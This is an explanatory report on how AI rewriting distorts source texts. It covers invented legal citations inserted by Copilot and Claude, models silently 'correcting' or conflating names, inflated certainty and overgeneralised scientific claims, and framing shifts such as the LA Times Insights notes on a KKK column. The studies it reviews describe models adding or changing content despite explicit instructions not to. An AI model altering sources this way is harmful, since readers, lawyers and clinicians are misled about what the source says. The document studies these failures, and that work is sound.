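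In *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe*, a lawyer described his request much more clearly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025), a law blog post, reproduces part of his declaration to the court. He had researched the brief on Westlaw, a standard legal database, then pasted sections into Microsoft's Copilot and told it to improve the writing, expecting it to fix grammar, spelling and clumsy sentences. He pasted the results back without reviewing them carefully and missed two invented citations that Copilot had inserted. He explained that *Page v. Parsons*, a decision that lawyers often cite in that area of law, had not seemed out of place to him.

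By this account, Copilot added false citations to a brief that already had real ones. The blog's author can't vouch for the story but finds it plausible, having seen AI hallucinate both when revising text and when writing from scratch. The court imposed no formal sanctions because it was satisfied with the remedies the lawyer's side had offered, such as repaying legal fees and giving $5,000 to legal aid.

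Lawyers in this position have a motive to say they used AI only for editing, because that sounds less careless than asking it to write the brief. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected one such explanation. According to Legal Newsline, a Dallas lawyer first denied using AI and then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. The court concluded that AI had written a substantial part of her reply brief, if not all of it, and that she had not been forthcoming. It fined her $2,500.

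Totals of court cases can't be used to estimate how often AI polishing adds fake citations. One tracker that LAist mentions had found more than 600 US cases in which lawyers cited non-existent legal authority because of AI. That total includes cases where lawyers used AI for research or had it write whole documents, and it leaves out briefs that AI edited without adding fake citations.

### A citation that Claude reformatted

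The copyright case *Concord v. Anthropic* is better evidence, because anyone can compare the altered citation with the real article. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, over song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample, and Anthropic's expert witness cited an article from *The American Statistician* to support her figure.

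Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained the citation error in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found the article through Google, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article is "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. Dukanovic doesn't say whether Claude opened the link. If it didn't, it had little more than a web address from which to produce the title and authors.

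Claude changed two other references in the same document when formatting them. The title *Computing Necessary Sample Size* became *Sample Size Estimation*, and the organisation Windward Environmental became "Lower Windward Environmental". The new title is a fair paraphrase, which would be harmless in most sentences but makes a source harder to find.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), lawyers checked an expert's citations by hand but didn't notice that one gave the wrong title and authors. They had opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the expert's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and found it hard to see how a human check could have missed it. The court considered the matter less grave than it had first appeared, because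 the article was real and a person had found it. It still struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and noted that the error damaged the credibility of the expert's whole declaration.

The article exists and supports the expert's claim, so the lawyers had no need to hide a larger role for AI in finding it. That makes Dukanovic's account easier to believe than those of lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist. The incident also shows that a formatting request can be enough to make an AI invent details.

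### When a model overrules the source text

A model can also misrepresent a source text by replacing what it says with something true that the model learned in training. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay. The essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so the teacher won't learn of the student's mistake.

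To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues planted errors in 1,000 passages from Wikipedia by changing names of people, places and other things. They had two ways of choosing the false name. The "soft" method uses BERT, an older language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Words with similar uses have similar vectors. The researchers took the vector $v$ of the true name, added a small amount of random noise $\delta$, and picked the word in BERT's vocabulary that was closest to the result:

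$$\hat{v} = v + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \hat{e} = \arg\max_{w} \cos(\hat{v}, v_w)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise, $v_w$ is the vector of a candidate word $w$, and $\hat{e}$ is the false name. With little noise, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". In the "hard" method, a language model such as GPT-4o generated a different name of the same type and about the same length, for example "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

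Eight models then summarised and rephrased the altered passages. The prompt for rephrasing was "Rephrase the given text while preserving its meaning." Software looked for the true and false names in each output and counted a harmful correction if it found only the true one. The table gives these corrections as a percentage of all altered names.

| Model | Summary, soft | Summary, hard | Rephrasing, soft | Rephrasing, hard |
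|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88 | 2.53 | 5.37 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 2.11 | 10.47 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81 | 1.51 | 2.39 | 1.52 |
| o1 | 3.88 | 1.91 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 3.54 | 4.98 | 3.09 |
| Llama 8B | 4.78 | 1.86 | 5.44 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3B | 2.84 | 1.51 | 2.60 | 1.44 |
| Llama 1B | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.35 |

The percentages look low partly because many outputs contained neither name. GPT-4o's summaries left out 83% of the softly altered names. When a summary included at least one of the two names, it had only the true one about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth for rephrasing. The rates are much lower for hard alterations, perhaps because GPT-4o and similar models choose more believable replacements. The soft method shortens even a long name to a single word, which must sometimes produce an odd result that is easy to recognise as a mistake.

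Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more. The three Llama models support this under soft alteration, where their correction rate for rephrasing rises with size from 1.21% to 5.44%. GPT-4o also corrected more than GPT-4o-mini in every condition. But the Llama models barely differ under hard alteration, and o4-mini corrected more than the larger o1 in all four conditions. Larger models may have learned more facts that could conflict with the source, but size alone evidently doesn't determine how often they correct it.

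The researchers also describe three mechanisms. They identified these by reading outputs that contained both the true and the false name, where it is easier to see what the model did with the conflict:

- In *error correction*, the model openly disputes the source. Given a text that calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, it writes that the highest is Everest, not Kilimanjaro.
- In *coreference and homonym mixing*, the model loses track of which names belong together. It may treat IBM and International Business Machines as two companies, or confuse George Washington with the city.
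- In *conflation and fabrication*, the model combines separate things into a new claim. One source text has Leonardo DiCaprio starring in a film and Brad Pitt winning an award that year, and the output has both men starring in an award-winning film.

Only error correction fits the idea that a model knows better than its source. The other two mechanisms can make even an accurate text false, and the DiCaprio example could occur without an error in the source. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each mechanism appeared in a sample of outputs. For softly altered summaries, it rated error correction the strongest in its own outputs, while GPT-4o-mini's showed more conflation. These scores don't explain why a model silently replaced a name, because the sample had no outputs that gave only the true name.

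The model may have copied some of the apparent corrections from the passage instead of drawing on its own knowledge. The researchers describe altering the first appearance of a name, so later mentions may have kept the true one. When they reran one test with GPT-4o, leaving out names that appeared more than once, the correction rate for names in the first quarter of a passage fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. The rate for later names hardly changed.

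Every source text in this experiment contained deliberate errors, and an output counted as a correction only if it restored the truth, so the results don't measure how often a model damages an accurate text. Replacing a correct statement with what the model learned does no harm if the two agree, but it adds an error if the model's version is wrong or out of date. For example, a text might name a minister who took office after the model's training ended, or report a trial that contradicted earlier research. Li and colleagues didn't test such cases, and Wikipedia is probably a poor place to look for them, since models learn its contents well. The experiment does show that an instruction to preserve the meaning doesn't reliably stop a model from replacing a claim in the text with its own version.

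When the researchers told the models to use only the knowledge in the given text, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o made about half as many corrections in summaries of softly altered passages. The extra line is worth adding, but such instructions can fail. In the study of patient histories, the models filled in ages and blood pressures despite an explicit ban on additions. The instruction is also useful only for tasks such as formatting a citation or tidying a paragraph, since an explanation needs outside knowledge.

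## Claims made more certain or more general than the source

A rewrite can keep every name and number in the source and still claim more than the source does. It can state a claim with more confidence, which is certainty inflation, or extend it beyond the people, place or time that the evidence covers, which is overgeneralisation. In the made-up sentence about drug A and 120 adults, changing "may have lowered" to "lowered" inflates the certainty, but the claim is still only about the trial. "Drug A may lower blood pressure slightly more than placebo" keeps the doubt but overgeneralises, because it leaves out the trial and uses the present tense, so it covers anyone who might take the drug. "Drug A lowers blood pressure" makes both errors.

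Making a claim more certain or more general can alter a reader's decision, even though it adds no fact that the reader could look up. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia".

Readers also take a research conclusion to apply more widely when it is written as a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 conclusions applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). Some saw a conclusion as a generic, and others saw it in the past tense or with a hedge. Ratings were about a third of a point lower for the past-tense and hedged versions, in an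 analysis that also included 100 chatbot responses. Laypeople interpreted the generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a scientist may use one as shorthand for a single study's result without realising how broadly the public will read it.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they reword it. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change from a source text $x_o$ to a model's rewrite $x_M$ is

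$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive value means certainty inflation. What the researchers call certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ whose certainty changed in either direction:

$$CD(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_o, x_M) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}_{[\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0]}\right]$$

Estimating $c$ for one text at a time worked badly. An existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", and judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

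To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect). GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more human annotator, though people often disagree on the question it is judging.

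A separate test gives a rough idea of how often the judge raises false alarms. The researchers had models edit scientific sentences to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, then gave an earlier version of the judge 100 pairs of each type. It detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. It also reported a change in 13 of the pairs that were meant to be equal, nine of them increases. Some of those 13 may really have differed in certainty, since the researchers themselves often disagreed about pairs of this type. Still, false alarms could account for most of a 12% or 13% distortion rate, but not most of a rate above 50%.

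### Rates for single sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers had chosen half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified the X-ray sentences. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, then the number of increases for every decrease.

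| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
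| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, which was roughly balanced on science, and Llama 3.3 70B, which was balanced on science but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-rays.

Some of the increases in certainty would matter to any reader. In one source sentence, the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest when the event is first experienced. Gemini's paraphrase changed "may be" to "is". Gemini also strengthened sentences that were already confident. For example, it changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a claim about the effect of a single meal.

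Most changes were smaller than that. The rates for news rewriting fall from 44–75% to 4–16% if only verdicts of "clearly" more or less certain count. Even by that count, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The percentages in the table are best read as the share of rewrites in which a careful reader might notice some change.

The instructions probably contributed too. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included "avoid copying phrases from the provided text" but no instruction to preserve the meaning. A model that follows it has to replace "may" or "suggests", and few substitutes have exactly the same strength. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying these sentences than when paraphrasing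 them.

News rewriting had the highest rates, but journalists also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on the news sentences journalists had written about these findings, and it detected a change in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. They don't treat this as a controlled comparison. The journalists had other editorial aims, possibly had more information than one sentence from the paper, and didn't receive the models' instructions. A fair test would give both the same finding and the same request.

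### Larger models and repeated rewriting

The problem persisted in larger models. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between the two Gemini models tested. The full GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46.1%, slightly above nano's 44.3%. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus's rate (27.4%) was only slightly lower than Haiku's (29.1%).

GPT-5.4 and Opus mostly erred in opposite directions, which the totals don't show. GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of 15.1% of the news findings and lowered it in 31%, so it more often made scientists sound less sure than they were. Opus raised it in 31.7% and lowered it in 24%. Even models released within a few months of one another can differ in this way, so it is too simple to say that models exaggerate.

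Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds in all. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly grew. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", with each change small enough to pass as a fair paraphrase of the previous version.

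The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, so they had more hedges to lose. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove the cause, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. The experiment also doesn't cover the mixed edits of a long writing job, where a person might notice a missing "may".

### Rates for whole documents

The rates per claim were lower for longer texts, which give a model more context. When the five models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original had changed in certainty. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a much larger imbalance than for single sentences. For 800 full sets of X-ray findings, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. Belem and colleagues haven't checked this version of the judge against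 human readers, so they present the results as initial evidence.

Du and colleagues reported far higher rates for medical records. They took 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports and used software to find 9,184 places where a cue such as "likely", "possible" or "no evidence of" applied to a condition. GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for a patient. The rewrites left out about half or more of the conditions. Of those that remained, 38% to 45% appeared as definite statements without the original cue, and only 1% to 2% became more hedged.

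The direction of the result agrees with most of Belem and colleagues' results, but its size is harder to trust. More than a third of the cues were denials such as "no" or "negative for", which express no doubt. In the cases that two of the researchers checked, the software had extracted the condition and its cue correctly only 82% of the time. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It turned 45% of the retained conditions into definite statements when it rewrote records for patients, but changed certainty in only 20% of simplified X-ray sentences, counting both increases and decreases. The studies used different documents, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the gap.

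*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) offers a little evidence from medical practice. It compares AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed off. Where clinicians replaced text, 4,803 sections gained a hedge that the draft lacked and 3,135 lost all their hedges. This could mean that the drafts were too certain, but clinicians may also have been adding their own doubts.

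### Findings stretched beyond the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most of these (4,300) condensed 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the other 600 condensed 100 full medical articles. Two coders looked for three features in the way each text stated its results:

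- a generic, which applies the result to a whole category without a number or a word like "some" ("parental warmth is protective");
- the present tense, which extends a result beyond the sample that produced it;
- a recommendation, such as advice that doctors should use a treatment.

A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one such statement. A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of the texts, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. That is far higher than the agreement about certainty in Belem and colleagues' study, presumably because tense and quantifiers are explicit in the text.

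The clearest results come from the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained one for the six models that received all three of the study's prompts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
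| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

A diabetes trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, without mentioning the dose, duration or comparison with placebo.

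Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the plain request, the rate rose from 51% for Llama 2 to 89% for Llama 3.3. It also rose from 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o, but was 41% for the even newer ChatGPT-4.5. Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40% is twice the abstracts' rate, and a test with 100 summaries can miss a real difference.

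For the full articles, the human baseline was *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. These summaries were about as likely as the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds were 4.85 times those of the human summaries. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds exaggerates the ratio of percentages when the event is common. For example, Llama 3.3's odds were 39 times those of the abstracts, but its percentage (89%) was only about four and a half times theirs (20%). The human summaries are also a demanding comparison because experts wrote them for other experts, and a university press office might have done worse.

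For example, Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary was broader than its source. They didn't judge whether the broader claim was true, and the 73% figure comes from one model with one prompt.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Grawitch objects that readers expect a summary to interpret, and that abstracts are among the most cautious texts scientists write, so almost any natural retelling will count as an error. One of the study's own examples supports the first point. An abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary said that it "is associated with" less cancer in the same group, which few readers would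 call a distortion.

The claim about abstracts is weaker. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a single language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result, and in some fields the model rated the abstract as stronger than the discussion section. If that holds more widely, even a faithful summary of an abstract may sound more certain than the paper. The objection does show that the rates shouldn't be read as rates of falsehood. The study that reported them counts a change from one dulaglutide trial to "effective and safe" the same as a change from "was" to "is", and it doesn't estimate how many of its cases resemble each.

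There seems to be no formal replication on newer models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, though Grawitch notes that a test on one article is anecdotal. In the later study of generics, Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots which wording would best report a significant finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people, while DeepSeek-V3.1 usually preferred "This study suggests", as most people did. A chatbot's choices in a survey may not match how it writes summaries, but the ChatGPT-5 result gives some reason to doubt that the problem disappeared with ChatGPT-4o.

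### Does asking for accuracy help?

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be accurate, and the studies seem to disagree about whether this works.

| Study | Added instruction | Task | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Introduce no inaccuracies | Summarise an abstract | A generic, present-tense or advisory conclusion | Odds 1.9 times as high |
| Belem and colleagues | Preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, preserve the degree of certainty | Paraphrase one finding | Any change in certainty | 50.6% fell to 40.1% |
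| Belem and colleagues | The same three instructions | Rewrite one finding as news | Any change in certainty | 64.3% fell to 41.9% |
| Du and colleagues | Use only the source, add no diagnoses, keep hedged statements hedged | Summarise or rewrite a medical record | A hedge or denial that became a definite statement | 38–45% fell to 24–40% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt never mentioned scope or certainty, whereas Belem and colleagues tested a line about certainty. The closest equivalents to Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt in that experiment were the lines about meaning and hallucination, which lowered the share of paraphrases with raised certainty only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the line about certainty lowered it to 19.4%. In news rewriting, the general lines helped more, but increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases by almost two to one. Increases and decreases roughly balanced once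 the researchers added the line about certainty. This is an improvement on average, but any single rewrite may still misstate the certainty, since about 40% changed it in one direction or the other.

The studies also measured different faults: Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation, and Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty. "Drug A may lower blood pressure" would count as overgeneralised because of its present tense, though it is no more certain than the original. Results for Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, give some sign that one fault can occur without the other. It overgeneralised more than any other model in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but when Belem and colleagues gave it single sentences, it lowered certainty at least as often as it raised it. With whole abstracts, however, it raised certainty 3.6 times as often as it lowered it. An instruction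 that reduces one fault could easily leave the other unchanged or even make that other fault worse.

So the results don't contradict each other, but the backfire still needs an explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, though they acknowledge that this is untested. Summary length may also explain it. A summary counted as generalised if it contained a single generalised statement, so a prompt that led to longer, more detailed summaries would raise the rate even if each sentence were as careful as before. Their analysis accounted for the model, prompt, temperature and retesting, but not for length.

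Asking some newer models for accuracy makes claims less certain or narrower than the source. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT existed. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. It also added qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, it added about 80% as many of these qualifications and retracted just as many claims. When asked to polish the paragraph, it added almost no unsupported qualifications.

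Two PhD students compared a selection of these changes with the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, while most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new. But when the source text is already accurate, the instruction "make this accurate" encourages a model to change claims that should stay as they are.

It seems safer to tell the model to keep every "may" and "suggests", the past tense, and the people and period studied. There is limited support for the instruction to keep hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense but didn't test an instruction to use it, and none of these studies tested all the instructions together.

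### What might cause the change

Belem and colleagues tested several explanations for certainty distortion, including chance, since a model normally picks each word partly at random. When they made the models always take the most probable next token, distortion became more common, and most of the additional changes increased the certainty. So the distortion comes from the wording the models favour most. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralisation, with 76% lower odds when they set the randomness to zero. Until someone measures both faults on the same outputs, removing randomness is not a dependable remedy.

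Shortening may also explain part of the added certainty, because hedges are easy to cut. Shorter rewrites did inflate certainty more often, but several models still raised it in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

The models might also strengthen claims they already treat as true. This is plausible because, in Li and colleagues' experiment, models sometimes replaced a false name in the source text with the true one. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked each model whether it supported or opposed the scientific claims and how certain it was, then compared the answers with the changes in its rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain the changes, and models were no more likely to inflate claims they agreed with than claims they doubted.

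Models seem to recognise hedges better than they preserve them. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts from medical records and asked it to sort them into five levels, from definitely absent to under investigation. It was right 78% of the time, though it did worst on "possible". When the same model wrote ordinary summaries and patient versions, it kept the original level for fewer than half of the conditions it included.

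The remaining possible explanation is habits learned in training. Science journalism favours confident verbs, and a model trained on a lot of it may write that way even when the source text is more cautious. This would help explain the high rates for news, but not why plain paraphrases of scientific findings also become more certain, since academic prose is full of hedges. Belem and colleagues suggest that preference training may also reward decisive answers, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

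## Framing: changed emphasis, tone and attribution

A rewrite can keep every fact in its source, and every hedge such as "may" or "suggests", and still change what readers think happened. Framing is the emphasis, tone, order and attribution that lead readers to one interpretation of the same facts. No rewrite can avoid framing, because a writer has to put one fact first and choose between words such as "claimed" and "explained".

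Take a made-up news item:

> Bus journeys on Mill Road rose by 4% after the new bus lane opened, the council said. Ana Ruiz, who owns a café there, called the lane a waste of money.

A model could change its framing in three ways:

- *Altered sentiment or emphasis.* "A Mill Road café owner has called the new bus lane a waste of money. The council said bus journeys rose by 4% after it opened." The facts are the same, but the complaint now comes first.
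- *An unsupported description of a source or motive.* "Ana Ruiz, who fears losing customers, called the lane a waste of money." The motive is plausible, but it is a guess.
- *A moved opinion.* "Bus journeys rose by 4%, but the lane was a waste of money." Ruiz's opinion has become the writer's. With "is seen as a waste of money", it would belong to no one in particular.

### When a frame is false

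Two different frames can both be accurate. A reviewer can test a rewrite's frame by writing down, as a plain claim, what its readers would believe that readers of the source text wouldn't, and then checking that claim. The frame is false if the claim is untrue, or if readers will wrongly think it came from the source text. If both groups of readers would believe the same things, the frame is different but not false.

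Putting the complaint first passes this test. Readers may remember Ruiz better than the 4%, but they aren't told anything false. Guessing at her motive fails, because readers will assume that a reporter asked her. Stating her opinion as fact also fails, since Ruiz calling the lane a waste of money doesn't mean it was one.

The test's weakness is that someone has to guess what readers will believe. Researchers can survey people instead, as Peters and colleagues did when they asked how widely a conclusion applied, but few studies of framing include a survey.

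### The Los Angeles Times and the Ku Klux Klan

The test is harder to apply when every sentence is true. In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* launched Insights, an AI tool that added context to opinion pieces, including views opposed to the writer's. Within a day the paper had removed the tool's notes from a column by Gustavo Arellano. The column marked 100 years since Anaheim, in Orange County, California, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its council, and argued that the city shouldn't forget this part of its past.

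TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reproduces two notes that Insights placed under "different views on the topic". According to the first, local historical accounts occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". According to the second, critics think attention to the Klan's past influence distracts from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city, and some residents see recent Klan rallies as isolated incidents.

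Arellano, unexpectedly, defended the first note. He thought the "AI actually got that right", Reilly reports for CNN in *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, because people in Orange County had been minimising the 1920s Klan ever since it existed. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, hadn't seen the note but defended the tool. He argued that the note's removal showed there were checks and balances, and called the incident a lesson that AI "is not fully there yet". He said Insights was meant to give readers who disagree with a column an alternative view, with references.

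Taken alone, the first note passes the test. By Arellano's account the local histories do minimise the Klan, and the note ends with a criticism of them for it. But a reader who finds the note under the heading "different views on the topic" will probably take it as an argument against the column, and believe that the paper was offering the softer history as a reasonable alternative to Arellano's. The note contains no argument for the softer history, and its description of people playing down the Klan supports his case for remembering it. The note was accurate but its placement was misleading, though a reader who got as far as "minimizing its ideological threat" might not have been misled. The second note is harder to judge because it doesn't name the critics. If nobody had made that argument, the tool invented the opposition.

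Some of the coverage also had a framing problem. Reilly describes the notes as "pro-KKK arguments" and writes that the AI's opposing views called the Klan "white Protestant culture" responding to change. He attributes the local histories' opinion to the tool and leaves out the criticism at the end of the note.

The paper's editors did not review the notes before publication. The Present Age, a newsletter, quotes a union official at the paper who called them "unvetted by editorial staff". An editor could have deleted the note or moved it out from under the heading. The format probably contributed too, because a slot for opposing views leads the AI to supply some even when there are no good ones, much as the usual opening of a case history leads it to supply an age that the patient never gave.

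Insights also made errors that were easier to spot. Reilly reports that its response to a column on President Trump and the Los Angeles wildfires left out Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from the city. He also cites a review by Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, that found some of the tool's points weren't in the sources cited for them. The newspaper kept the tool on its other opinion pieces.

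### Counting changes in sentiment

Judging notes one at a time gives no idea of how often models change a frame. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, counted one kind of change, in sentiment. They had models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then labelled each original and each summary positive, negative or neutral. If $f_c$ is the label of the original and $f_s$ the label of its summary, the rate of framing change over $n$ pairs is

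$$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f_c^{(i)} \neq f_s^{(i)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. The table gives the rate as a percentage.

| Model | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 14.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | 26.2 | 34.5 |
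| Gemma 3 27B (added later) | 41.9 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (added later) | 45.9 | 27.8 |

The study has two overall figures for how often models changed the sentiment of a text. The July 2025 version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports 21.86% of cases, the average of the eight rates for the first four models. After a peer reviewer asked about other models, Alessa and colleagues added Gemma and Qwen, and the version published that December gives 26.42%, the average of all twelve rates. The figure rose only because the two added models had higher rates, especially on interviews. None of the six models was among the strongest available even in 2025, so the study is weak evidence about the best current ones.

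Most changes were small. In the July data, which cover the first four models, nearly all were to or from neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of interview summaries and in 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that models tend to play down praise. Only Phi-3 mini showed that tendency, however. The other three models changed reviews about equally in both directions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, made 8.1% of them less positive and 7.9% more positive.

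The researchers also measured emphasis. They split each original into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its score for the beginning was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On average, 5.94% of summaries were biased in this way in July and 10.12% in December, and the increase again came from the two added models. This bias could matter for a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints. But writers often put their main point first, so a good summary may also resemble the opening. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.05 threshold is a simple rule of thumb.

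### Why a change in sentiment is weak evidence of falsehood

A changed label can mean little, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's price, apps and appearance and still enjoys it "most of the time", but complains about its storage, connection, speakers and battery, and is returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the apps and customisation, lists most of the faults, and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the paper counts the pair as a framing change.

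Yet every statement in the summary matches the review. The summary leaves out some of the praise, so a reader might think the customer liked the tablet a little less than they did. But if either label is wrong, it is "neutral", because the customer was disappointed enough to return the tablet, which is what a shopper would most want to know.

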